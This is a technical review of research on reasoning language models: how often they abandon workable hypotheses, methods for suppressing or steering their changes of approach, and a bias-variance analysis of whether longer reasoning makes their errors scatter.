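Runs that abandoned a workable hypothesis had only 7 percent higher odds of ending in a wrong answer than runs that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the model lost time, spending a median of about a fifth of the run on other approaches after abandoning a hypothesis. It returned to the hypothesis in 71 percent of cases on the 24 Game, 43 percent on ZebraLogic and 22 percent on PlanBench, and when it didn't, it could still reach the answer another way. These results don't fit well with the account given by Wang and colleagues, in which dropped ideas explain many of the failures.

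The token figures overstate the waste, however. They include everything the model wrote after abandoning a branch until it returned, or until the run ended if it never did. Those tokens weren't wasted if another approach produced the correct answer.

The odds ratio may understate the harm of leaving a good branch, because Li and colleagues compare runs of equal length. Leaving a good branch mainly makes a run longer, and longer runs fail more often, so holding length constant removes some of the harm they are trying to measure. If most of the flagged abandonments are not really abandonments, that mislabeling will also shrink a true effect towards 1. Running out of tokens doesn't seem to add harm that the odds ratio misses, since runs that abandoned a hypothesis hit the limit less often than comparable runs that didn't. The best control for difficulty is to compare runs within problems that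 Qwen3-8B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. In that comparison the odds ratio was 0.83, again not clearly different from 1.

The ratio of 10.12 calls for caution because ARBOR flags a premature commitment when the model settles on an answer that fails the program's test for a correct solution. If that answer is the final one, the run is wrong by definition, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a note to an appendix table. When they counted only commitments in the middle of a trace that the model later revised, the ratio dropped to 2.11 overall and to 1.41 within the same problems, and the latter could be due to chance.

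Invalid derivations make a fairer comparison with abandonment, because a model can recover from one. Their ratio is 2.90 overall and 4.57 within the same problems. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of invalid derivations on each of the three tasks. On these puzzles, building on a false step harms the answer much more than leaving a good line too early. Leaving a bad line too late also wastes tokens. Runs that hit the token limit used 56 percent of their tokens on states from which no solution was reachable, compared with 43 percent for runs that finished.

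### Solutions found and then lost

The last row of the table shows that runs in which Qwen3-8B had a complete correct solution and then looked for another had far lower odds of ending wrong (odds ratio 0.08). Taken at face value, this would mean that continuing to search is one of the best things a model can do.

It means nothing of the kind, because a run can only search on after a solution if it has found one. The runs it is compared with include all those that never found a solution, and most of them had little chance of ending right. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 400 never find a solution and end wrong. Another 300 find one and stop, and all of them end right. The last 300 find one and search on, and 30 of these lose it and end wrong. The odds of a wrong ending are 30 to 270 for the runs that search on and 400 to 300 for the others, which gives

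(30/270) / (400/300) = 0.083.

In this example, continuing to search turned 30 right answers into wrong ones and corrected no wrong answers, yet the odds ratio is almost exactly the one Li and colleagues report. Comparing runs of the same problem gives 0.14 but doesn't fix this, since some runs find a solution and others don't. The useful comparison would be between runs that stop after finding a solution and runs that find one and continue.

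Of the runs that ended with a wrong answer or hit the token limit, 17.3 percent on ZebraLogic, 30.8 percent on the 24 Game and 14.8 percent on PlanBench had reached a complete correct solution at some point. Among the failed 24 Game runs that had reached a correct solution, 54 percent went on to commit to a wrong answer and 34 percent ran out of tokens. In the same group on ZebraLogic, where most failures come from hitting the token limit, 67 percent ran out of tokens. On PlanBench, 77 percent committed to a wrong plan.

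In one 24 Game trace, the model restarted its search after it had found a correct answer. With the numbers 4, 6, 10 and 11, it found (4 × 6) × (11 − 10) = 24 and confirmed that the expression was valid. The puzzle required only one solution, but the model then considered whether the parentheses could go somewhere else or whether it had overlooked a division, and a few sentences later it was adding 11 and 10.

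Li and colleagues class this as underthinking because the model abandons a line of reasoning that has succeeded, though they note that the literature calls it overthinking. If the model were forced to answer early at several points, this would probably appear as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. It is also stronger evidence of lost answers than Wang and colleagues' 70 percent figure, because a program verified the solution, so nobody had to guess whether an unfinished idea would have worked. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the model and tasks differ. But more than one in seven failed runs on each task reached a complete solution, which is a much stricter requirement than a promising thought.

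## When switching helps, and what happens when it is suppressed

A model that abandons a workable idea loses time and sometimes misses the correct answer, but a model that never switched could not recover from a bad start. Whether a model should switch depends on how good the alternatives are and on what the attempt so far has revealed. Several teams have tried to make reasoning models switch less, which also tests how much switching contributes to wrong answers.

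### Why failure is a reason to switch

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, give a simple mathematical model of this choice. A reasoner picks approach i with probability π_i, and an attempt by that approach succeeds with probability θ_i. Suppose a problem has two approaches. Approach A works 60 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and the reasoner starts with A 60 percent of the time. A single attempt then succeeds with probability

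0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

If the reasoner instead tosses a coin before its attempt and switches approach on heads, it is equally likely to end up with A or B, and its chance of success falls to 0.40. Such random switching helps only if the reasoner's own choices are worse than random ones.

A failed attempt changes the odds because it carries information. Let the reasoner finish its first attempt, find that it failed, and try once more:

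| First approach | Chance of starting with it and failing | Second attempt succeeds if it stays | Second attempt succeeds if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Staying adds 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.208 to the chance of success, and switching adds 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.240. Over two attempts, the reasoner solves the problem 64.8 percent of the time if it stays and 68 percent if it switches. Switching does better because B fails so often that 57 percent of failed first attempts used B, even though the reasoner prefers A.

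For any number of approaches, the gain from switching is

gain = ρ × Σ π_i (1 − θ_i)(θ̄_(−i) − θ_i),

where ρ is the probability of switching after a failure and θ̄_(−i) is the average success rate of the other approaches. The gain can be negative. If the reasoner in the example started with A 80 percent of the time, a failed attempt would more likely have been an attempt by A, and switching would lower its chances by 6.4 points. The break-even point is two thirds. So a reasoner that is good at choosing an approach should often try the same one again, even after it has failed once.

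Unlike in the mathematical model, a half-finished approach in real reasoning is usually worth more than a fresh start, which favors staying with it. But a true dead end will fail every time, which favors switching. The mathematical model also assumes that the reasoner knows when an attempt has failed. A language model can only estimate this as it reasons, and if its estimates are unreliable, acting on them is close to switching at random.

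Choraria and colleagues didn't test this on real traces, because a word like "wait" can mark a real change of approach or just dithering. They tested a related choice on 1,024 very hard maths problems, where a model could either make 16 independent attempts or concentrate on six varied openings and rework the ones that failed. With reworking, the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 64 percent of the problems at least once, down from 90 percent with independent attempts. The instruction-tuned version of another small model, OLMo-3 7B, improved from 68 to about 81 percent. Choraria and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, arguing that base models, which haven't had it, have more approaches left to discover. That may be right, although the base version of OLMo-3 also improved with reworking.

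### Changes of approach in real traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at whether changing strategy partway through goes with better answers. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning, the smallest on maths, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and the other two on maths only. GPT-4o then read more than a million of their traces and marked those with a clear change of strategy. About 6 percent had one.

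For the smallest model, traces with a change of strategy were right 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.4 percent for the rest. Most of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks. By the paper's counts, Rush Hour supplied about 83 percent of the traces with a change, and the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle whether it changed strategy or not. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 percent, and comparing answers to the same problem shrank that gap from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, traces with a change were right about twice as often as the others, but when answers to the same problem were compared, the difference could be due to chance.

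The remaining 8 points could still reflect reverse causation, since a model may change strategy because the attempt is going badly. These models were also small and only lightly trained to reason. The paper includes a check on DeepSeek-R1, but the results are hard to rely on because the text reports changes in at most 0.25 percent of R1's traces, while a table reports almost 5 percent. In the same table, R1 solves only about half of the MATH-500 problems, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 92.5 percent on the hardest level of that test.

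In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the model again after each answer, using a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On maths, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Simply rerunning the model would have produced roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction, so the second pass was better than the first.

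About 23 percent of the wrong answers became right, but about the same share of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 80 percent accuracy would drop to about 66 percent. The experiment also had no second pass with a neutral cue, so it can't show whether changing approach helped or whether a second attempt alone would have had the same effect.

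### Agents that stay too long

A model can also fail by persisting with a wrong approach. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with language models that search a small collection of invented documents. One question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead from the Trials to the curator and then to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents follows the Trials' organizing committee and does not reach the answer.

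Before the model started, Xiao and Yu filled its history with ten searches along the dead end, written as if the model had made them. For comparison, they used a history of the same length and structure that contained irrelevant searches. The model then had 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a switch if at least one of the model's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

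Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead-end history than after the irrelevant one. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell by 63.5 percentage points, from 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant history to 23.5 percent after the dead end. Two dead-end searches were enough to produce a large drop. For the other seven models that switched less, the drop ranged from 3.6 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 17.4 (GLM-5), with Claude Opus 5 at 15. These seven nearly always switched after the irrelevant history, so even GLM-5 found the productive route in more than four fifths of trials after the dead end.

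People are more reluctant to abandon a failing course of action when they chose it themselves. Xiao and Yu found no sign of this in the models, which switched about as often when the notes described the dead-end work as someone else's as when they described it as the model's own. A simpler explanation for the models' persistence is that language models tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given. The prompt after the dead-end searches may have added to this, because it included an instruction to continue the investigation from where it left off.

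The searches were also planted. In another test with no planted history, the first result pages steered the model's own searches towards the dead end. Many trials ended before the model reached an unrigged search, but when it reached one, it usually switched. The experiment therefore shows that a record of failed work can keep a model stuck, most of all Qwen3-Next, but it does not show how often models get stuck this way on their own.

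### A penalty on switch words

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce underthinking with a penalty on words such as "alternatively". A model computes its token probabilities from scores, and the penalty changes the scores of the switch words only:

new score = score − α during the first β tokens of a thought, and score afterwards.

Subtracting α divides the odds of a word by e^α. Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600, so the odds fall by a factor of about 20 for the first 600 tokens of each thought. A switch word with a 30 percent chance of coming next drops to about 2 percent, while one with a 95 percent chance drops only to 49 percent. The penalty therefore prevents most switches when the switch word was unlikely, but still allows many when it was very likely.

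They picked these values by testing QwQ-32B-Preview on 60 older competition problems, then applied them elsewhere without retuning:

| Model and test | Accuracy without → with penalty | Switch words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 (hardest level) | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
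| Qwen-32B distilled from R1, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but the largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction in switch words. QwQ used two-thirds fewer switch words on GPQA Diamond and gained only 1.5 points.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case, because the penalty removed 59 percent of its switch words but only about 4 percent of its errors. Even that small gain may be noise, since sampling 32 answers to each of 30 problems could easily produce a one-point change in accuracy. If hasty switching caused most of R1's mistakes, removing more than half of the switch words should have prevented many more of them. Taking the most common of four R1 answers raised accuracy to 79.3 percent without changing how the model thought.

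R1 may have kept switching without announcing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that after some of these words were penalized, models made more checks and changes of direction introduced by other words. The penalty also blocks justified switches, which were common in Li and colleagues' puzzles, and losing those could offset any gain from blocking harmful ones. The R1 result therefore doesn't rule out that some switches made it miss the right answer, but it does make it unlikely that switch words themselves are a large part of the problem.

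Prompting the model to persist worked even less well. When the prompt told R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, it still used 12 switch words per answer, and its accuracy slipped to 72.4 percent.

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, went further with NoWait, a method that lowers the scores of 17 words so far that the model almost never writes them. They chose the words from those that most often opened a new paragraph in QwQ-32B's traces. The list includes "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", as well as "but", "now" and "any", which have many uses besides changing direction.

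Accuracy hardly changed on the two harder maths tests. QwQ-32B went from 73.3 to 71.3 percent on AIME 2024 with 16 percent fewer tokens, and from 66.7 to 68 percent on AIME 2025 with 31 percent fewer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B also stayed within about 3 points of their normal scores on these tests while using 14 to 26 percent fewer tokens. Kimi-VL, a small model that reasons about images, used about half as many tokens and scored 3.4 points lower on average.

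The models still checked their work when the words were banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times when it could use the words. With the words banned, it still rejected a false root of the equation and tested its solution. The ban seems to have removed the repetition and kept the useful check, at least in that trace.

The smaller Qwen3 models did much worse under the ban, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models learned to reason by imitating the output of stronger models, and Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that they depend on the wording they copied. For such models, "wait" may help start the check.

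### Steering the activations

SEAL leaves the vocabulary alone and changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to choosing a token. Chen and colleagues split a model's traces at blank lines and used keywords to sort the pieces into three groups. Execution pieces carry out the solution, reflection pieces check it, and transition pieces change the approach. They recorded the activations at the end of each piece and averaged them by group. The steering direction is

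S = average for execution − average for reflection and transition.

At every blank line in the model's thinking, SEAL adds S to the model's activations, which makes the model more likely to continue the solution. Subtracting S should in principle make it check and switch more often.

In the deeper layers, execution pieces were clearly separate from reflection and transition pieces, which were much closer to each other. The activations therefore carry information about whether the model is continuing or reconsidering. As constructed, however, the direction combines rechecking with changing approach, so its effects can't be attributed to either one alone.

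Chen and colleagues did penalize transition words and reflection words separately. On MATH-500, penalizing only transition words raised accuracy by 1.2 points in the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1, and by 0.4 points in a 7-billion-parameter one, but lowered it by 0.2 points in QwQ-32B-Preview. Penalizing only reflection words raised accuracy by 8.0 and 2.4 points in the two smaller models and lowered it by 1.6 points in QwQ-32B-Preview. In the two smaller models, most of the benefit came from less rechecking, which is further evidence against switching as the main cause of errors.

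SEAL's most impressive result on MATH-500 was raising the smallest model's score from 67 to 78 percent with 30 percent fewer tokens. Peng and colleagues later ran the same model on the same test and got 82 percent without SEAL and 82.6 percent with it. In the original test, Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can trap a small model in a loop, and they say that SEAL prevents endless rechecking. Much of the 11-point gain probably came from breaking such loops.

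The direction also doesn't work everywhere. Chen and colleagues took it from maths traces and found that it still helped on programming. But when Peng and colleagues applied SEAL to Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 79.9 to 24.8 percent on medical exam questions and from 58.9 to 24.3 percent on reasoning problems told as stories. These large drops could partly come from a fault in how they set up SEAL, which was a rival to their own method. If the drops are real, the vector encodes much more than a tendency to reconsider.

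### Choosing which switches to prevent

All three methods discourage reconsidering without evaluating the thought the model is about to leave. SmartSwitch, from Zhang and colleagues, is designed to be more selective. When the model writes a phrase such as "Alternatively", the software passes the thought the model has just left to a process reward model, a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, adds a message that the idea seems promising and deserves more work, and lets the model continue from there. It does this at most three times per problem.

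The reported gains are large. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 rose from 30 to 53.3 percent, and QwQ-32B rose from 63.3 to 73.3 percent. On AIME 2024, the five models gained 4 to 11 points, while their token use ranged from 14 percent lower to 2 percent higher. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scoring matters. On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 20 percent with no intervention, 18.9 percent when they intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three, and 36.7 percent when they intervened only when the score was high.

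That comparison is the right one to make, but the numbers look fragile. With the threshold at 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by at least 6.7 points in every model, and three of the five did worse than with no intervention. It's hard to see why five different models would share the same best cutoff to the hundredth. All ten SmartSwitch scores on the two AIME tests also match whole numbers of problems out of 30. The paper describes them as averages over 32 runs, which would almost never come out that way, so they may be single runs. With a far larger scoring model, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 24.8 percent. Scoring a thought before protecting it is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

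SteadyThought, the method of Peng and colleagues, trains the model. They first had a model solve olympiad problems and split each trace at the points where it switched thoughts. They then applied their test for promising thoughts, which makes the model continue from a single thought, and discarded the thoughts that failed. Each remaining thought gave a training pair, with the new, uninterrupted solution as the preferred continuation and everything the model had originally written after leaving the thought as the rejected one.

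Training then raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is

loss = −log σ( β × (log P(preferred) / its length − log P(rejected) / its length) − γ ),

where P is the probability the model gives to a continuation after the question and the thought. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants (this β has nothing to do with the 600 tokens above). Dividing by length matters because the rejected text is usually much longer, and a long text has a low total probability whatever its quality.

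Peng and colleagues compared their method with the other approaches, except SmartSwitch, on the same four models. The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy across three maths tests and one programming test, then the change in tokens.

| Method | R1-distilled 1.5B | Qwen3-8B | R1-distilled 14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-word penalty | +0.50, −1% | +1.75, −1% | +1.20, 0% | +0.05, +1% |
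| NoWait | −2.98, −42% | +0.87, −22% | −3.85, −26% | +0.80, −18% |
| SEAL | −1.13, −21% | +2.35, −9% | +1.07, −2% | +2.75, −10% |
| SteadyThought | +1.85, −30% | +4.00, −35% | +2.30, −19% | +2.93, −20% |

SteadyThought has the highest accuracy in every column and saves a fifth to a third of the tokens. Only NoWait sometimes saves more, and it lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 points in two of the models. Peng and colleagues had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the token savings are large and appear in all four models.

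The accuracy gains are less certain. Most of the 4-point gain for Qwen3-8B comes from the programming test, where its score rose from 71.8 to 83.2 percent. On the three maths tests, it gained about 1.5 points on average. The other three methods also raised the programming score, by 8.5 to 11.6 points, even though one of them, the switch-word penalty, left the length of the answers almost unchanged. Because four such different methods had nearly the same effect, the untreated score was probably unusually low.

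### Judgment or persistence?

A model that had only become more persistent would abandon both workable and hopeless lines of reasoning less often, whereas one with better judgment would abandon only the workable ones less often. Suppose a model normally abandons 40 percent of its workable lines and 60 percent of its hopeless ones. A blanket penalty on switching might cut these rates to 20 and 30 percent, while better judgment might cut only the first, to 20 percent. Either change would reduce the number of switches and could save tokens.

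SteadyThought may well teach persistence. Its training pairs include only thoughts that succeeded when continued, so they contain no case where switching was the right choice. The preferred text is also much shorter than the rejected text and may depend little on the thought it continues. The model could therefore be learning to write short correct solutions and nothing about when to switch.

Peng and colleagues tested whether training had only made the models stubborn, which would make them recover less often from a wrong first thought. They collected runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the first thought to be wrong, and had the trained and untrained models continue from that thought. The trained models recovered more often and used about 30 percent fewer tokens. The success rate rose from 13.2 to 20.3 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5 to 26.6 percent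 for Qwen3-8B. The trained models also wrote much shorter answers to maths questions in Chinese, although all the training was in English, so they had learned more than to avoid certain English words.

This is the best evidence that any of these methods does more than suppress switching, but it doesn't quite establish better judgment. A model can also recover from a wrong first thought by fixing a slip without changing its approach, and a general improvement at maths would raise the success rate too. A stricter test would use the computer-checkable puzzles of Li and colleagues to measure how often a model abandons workable lines of reasoning, and how often it abandons hopeless ones, before and after training. It would also include planted dead ends, like those Xiao and Yu used, because a model trained to persist is most likely to get stuck in them.

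## Random scatter or consistent drift

With more thinking, a model's answers can drift consistently in one direction or scatter randomly. Suppose a model says yes to the train question in 80 percent of runs with short thinking. If it says yes in only 20 percent of runs with long thinking, it has drifted to no, which it now gives as reliably as it used to give yes. If it says yes in 50 percent of the long runs, its answers have scattered, and it gives neither reliably. Both changes produce many flips, but the chance that two runs at the same thinking budget disagree stays at 32 percent in the first case and rises to 50 percent in the second.

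The bias-variance decomposition is an old statistical tool that separates consistent error from scattered error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reasoning models and found that their errors become more scattered the longer they reason. The finding has attracted a lot of criticism, some of it about the measure itself.

### Squared bias and variance

Write each run's answer as a list with a 1 for the option it chose and a 0 for the others. With two options, the correct answer is (1, 0). If 60 percent of runs are right, the average answer is (0.6, 0.4). The decomposition is

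error = bias² + variance.

The error is the average squared distance between a run's answer and the correct one. Bias² is the squared distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between a run's answer and the average answer. ("Bias" here means consistent error and has nothing to do with prejudice.)

At 60 percent accuracy, the average answer misses the correct one by 0.4 on each option, so bias² is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A run that picks the right option is also 0.4 away from the average on each option, and a run that picks the wrong one is 0.6 away. The variance is therefore 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. For any accuracy p,

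bias² = 2(1 − p)², variance = 2p(1 − p), error = 2(1 − p).

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

| Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

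In this simple case, error-incoherence equals accuracy. When a model's accuracy improves from 60 to 90 percent, its answers become steadier, with variance falling from 0.48 to 0.18, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The name could lead people to mistake that rise for a deterioration. The variance column is the better guide to how much answers scatter, since variance here is the chance that two runs disagree. Variance can also be calculated without a correct answer, so it can be used on moral questions, where bias has no agreed meaning.

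Consistent drift can also raise variance temporarily. As a model moves steadily from the wrong answer to the right one, its chance of answering correctly passes through 50 percent, where variance is highest. Someone who compared only the start and the middle of that shift would mistake it for random scatter.

Hägele and colleagues add up the variances across a set of questions and divide by the sum of the errors. When each question has two answer options, the result is the chance that the model would be right if rerun on a question it has just got wrong. This can differ from overall accuracy. A model that is always right on 70 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest scores 0, while one that is right 70 percent of the time on every question scores 0.7.

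### The logarithmic version

The main results on multiple-choice questions instead measure a run's error as −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. This error is small if the run was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong. The central answer is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities for each option, rescaled to add up to 1, and its error replaces bias². The variance term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the central answer and the individual runs, which measures how far their probabilities are from each other.

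Suppose a question has two options, and two runs give the correct option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean of the two runs' probabilities is 0.3 for each option, or 0.5 after rescaling. The average penalty is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.42. If both runs had given the correct option 0.3, the average penalty would still be 1.20, but all of it would be bias.

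That works sensibly when models state probabilities, as the commercial models did in the main experiments. The Qwen3 models just picked a letter, which counts as a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. The log of zero is infinite, so the paper's code replaces each zero with about one in a trillion. In the most detailed published criticism, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, work out what follows. For single letters, error-incoherence on a question is very nearly

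(1 − share of runs giving the most common answer) / (1 − share of runs giving the correct answer).

If the most common answer is correct, the numerator and denominator are equal and the result is about 1, however rarely the model gives a different answer. In the table, accuracies of 60 and 90 percent both score about 1. Graham and colleagues ran the paper's released code and found that eight right answers out of nine score 1.000, while eight identical wrong answers and one right one score 0.125. Three options with three votes each score 0.94, so a model that guesses at random counts as slightly less incoherent than one that is nearly always right.

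### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the programming tasks of SWE-Bench, and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes such as the wish to survive. They took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changing the examples, not from sampling noise.

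They sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-Bench, they counted actions instead of tokens and measured error by the unit tests a program failed. There, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same levels and slopes, although the larger ones were more accurate.

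The questions with longer reasoning were also harder, as usual. But the measure's tendency to rise with accuracy can't explain this result, because it would make incoherence fall as questions got harder. A more likely explanation is that errors on easy questions are more consistent. If a model answers quickly and is still wrong, it may have a firm misconception, or the answer key may be wrong, and in either case it will be wrong in the same way every time. There are many ways to get a hard question wrong, so errors on hard questions are more likely to vary.

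To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-Bench, the longer half was substantially more incoherent than the shorter, with similar accuracy in both halves. This is the paper's strongest result. When runs choose single letters, equal accuracy means equal total squared error, so a higher share of error from variance means more scatter.

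The open-ended versions of the safety questions have no correct letter to compare with, so the team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely those lists spread. The spread generally grew with reasoning length. This is weaker evidence, because two answers can differ in wording or emphasis without contradicting each other.

### Why larger budgets point the other way

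When the researchers raised the thinking budget or effort level on GPQA, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Asking for more thinking therefore made answers slightly less scattered, if anything, even though runs that happened to be long were much more scattered than short ones.

These results are compatible because comparing runs within a budget is different from comparing budgets. Suppose that some runs on a question go smoothly and others encounter a problem, such as a misremembered formula. At a small budget, smooth runs take 1,000 tokens and nearly always agree, while runs with a problem take 3,000 and give varying answers. At a larger budget, both kinds take twice as long, and the model fixes more of the problems before it answers. Longer runs therefore give more scattered answers within each budget, but the larger budget gives steadier answers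 overall.

If something like this is right, an unusually long run is mostly a symptom of trouble. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they leave room to backtrack and correct errors, though the companies don't publish how their budgets work. They also checked whether incoherence varied with how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces. They found no clear relation on GPQA. On MMLU, questions with more frequent "Wait"s had more incoherent errors, but the "Wait"s could again be a symptom of trouble.

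*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of the median split. On many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Long runs would then scatter more because of the questions, and we could conclude nothing about the models from the result. This is possible, but it also predicts that asking for longer reasoning would increase scatter, and for most of the models it did not. The critique is right that the split shows only a correlation, since the runs merely happened to differ in length. The budget experiment, where the team assigned the settings, is evidence that long thinking usually doesn't cause scatter.

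### Do larger models scatter more?

The idea behind the paper comes from a blog post by its co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Worries about superintelligent AI usually assume that it would consistently pursue one goal. Sohl-Dickstein objected that humans, apparently the smartest creatures, are "a hot mess" of inconsistent behavior. In a survey for the post, five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, people, organizations and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

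Results from the 2026 experiments were more mixed. On easy MMLU questions, errors were less incoherent in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest group, they were more incoherent in larger models, though the paper calls that trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise in incoherence on the hard MMLU questions.

The measure's dependence on accuracy can produce such a rise by itself. For example, two models might each answer ten questions ten times. On each of four questions, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the other six it is right seven times out of ten. It strays from its usual answer 18 times and makes 58 errors, so its error-incoherence is 18/58, or 0.31. The stronger model always gets the first four questions right and is right nine times out of ten on the others. It strays six times and makes six errors, so its error-incoherence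 is 1, about three times the weaker model's, even though it strays only a third as often.

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, including how often two samples disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families, so larger models gave steadier answers even to the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues had found similar trends with squared error, but those trends are weak evidence because the squared-error version also tends to rise with accuracy.

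These objections apply less to another experiment, in which the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seem to have learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably. But the networks had at most about 5 million parameters and were trained on only one kind of problem, so they are very different from reasoning models.

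### Averaging over several runs

Scatter has a simple remedy that drift doesn't. If someone averages E independent runs, the variance of the average is the variance of a single run divided by E, while the bias stays the same:

error-incoherence of the average = (variance / E) / (bias² + variance / E).

In the example with 60 percent accuracy, averaging four runs cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. Averaging 32 runs cuts error-incoherence to about 0.04 and total error from 0.80 to 0.335. Total error can never fall below the squared bias, 0.32.

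Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. They collected 320 samples per question, averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32, and compared ten non-overlapping groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. They point out that averaging is rarely practical for a model that acts in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again.

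Unlike averaging, majority voting also changes the bias. With two options and single runs that are right 60 percent of the time, a vote among five runs is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote among very many is almost always right. But if single runs are right only 40 percent of the time, a vote among five is right 32 percent of the time, and adding more votes makes the result worse. Voting makes the most common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. A steady verdict from a large vote can therefore hide a nearly even split among single runs.

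### Forced extra thinking

*Does Thinking More always Help?* attributes overthinking mainly to scatter. In its experiments, repeatedly adding "Wait" lengthened the reasoning of three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school maths, the smallest model was right 82.2 percent of the time at its normal length of about 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 15,980. The other models and maths tests showed a similar rise and fall.

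The paper explains both halves of this curve by growing variance. In its model, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with variance σ_π². The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with variance σ_r², whose peak is a distance d from the average answer. The expected reward is

1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²))).

If a player's darts land in a tight cluster beside the bull's-eye, a wider scatter will put a few in the center, which the paper calls the coverage effect. With an even wider scatter, most darts miss the board, which is the dilution effect. In the paper's model, d is the distance from the average answer to the target, σ_π² is the variance of the answers, and σ_r² is the variance of the reward function. The average reward peaks where σ_r² + σ_π² = d². With d = 3 and σ_r² = 1, it rises from 0.030 at an answer variance of 1 to 0.081 at 8, then drops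 to 0.038 at 99. The paper calls the early gains from extra thinking an illusion because the average answer gets no closer to the target.

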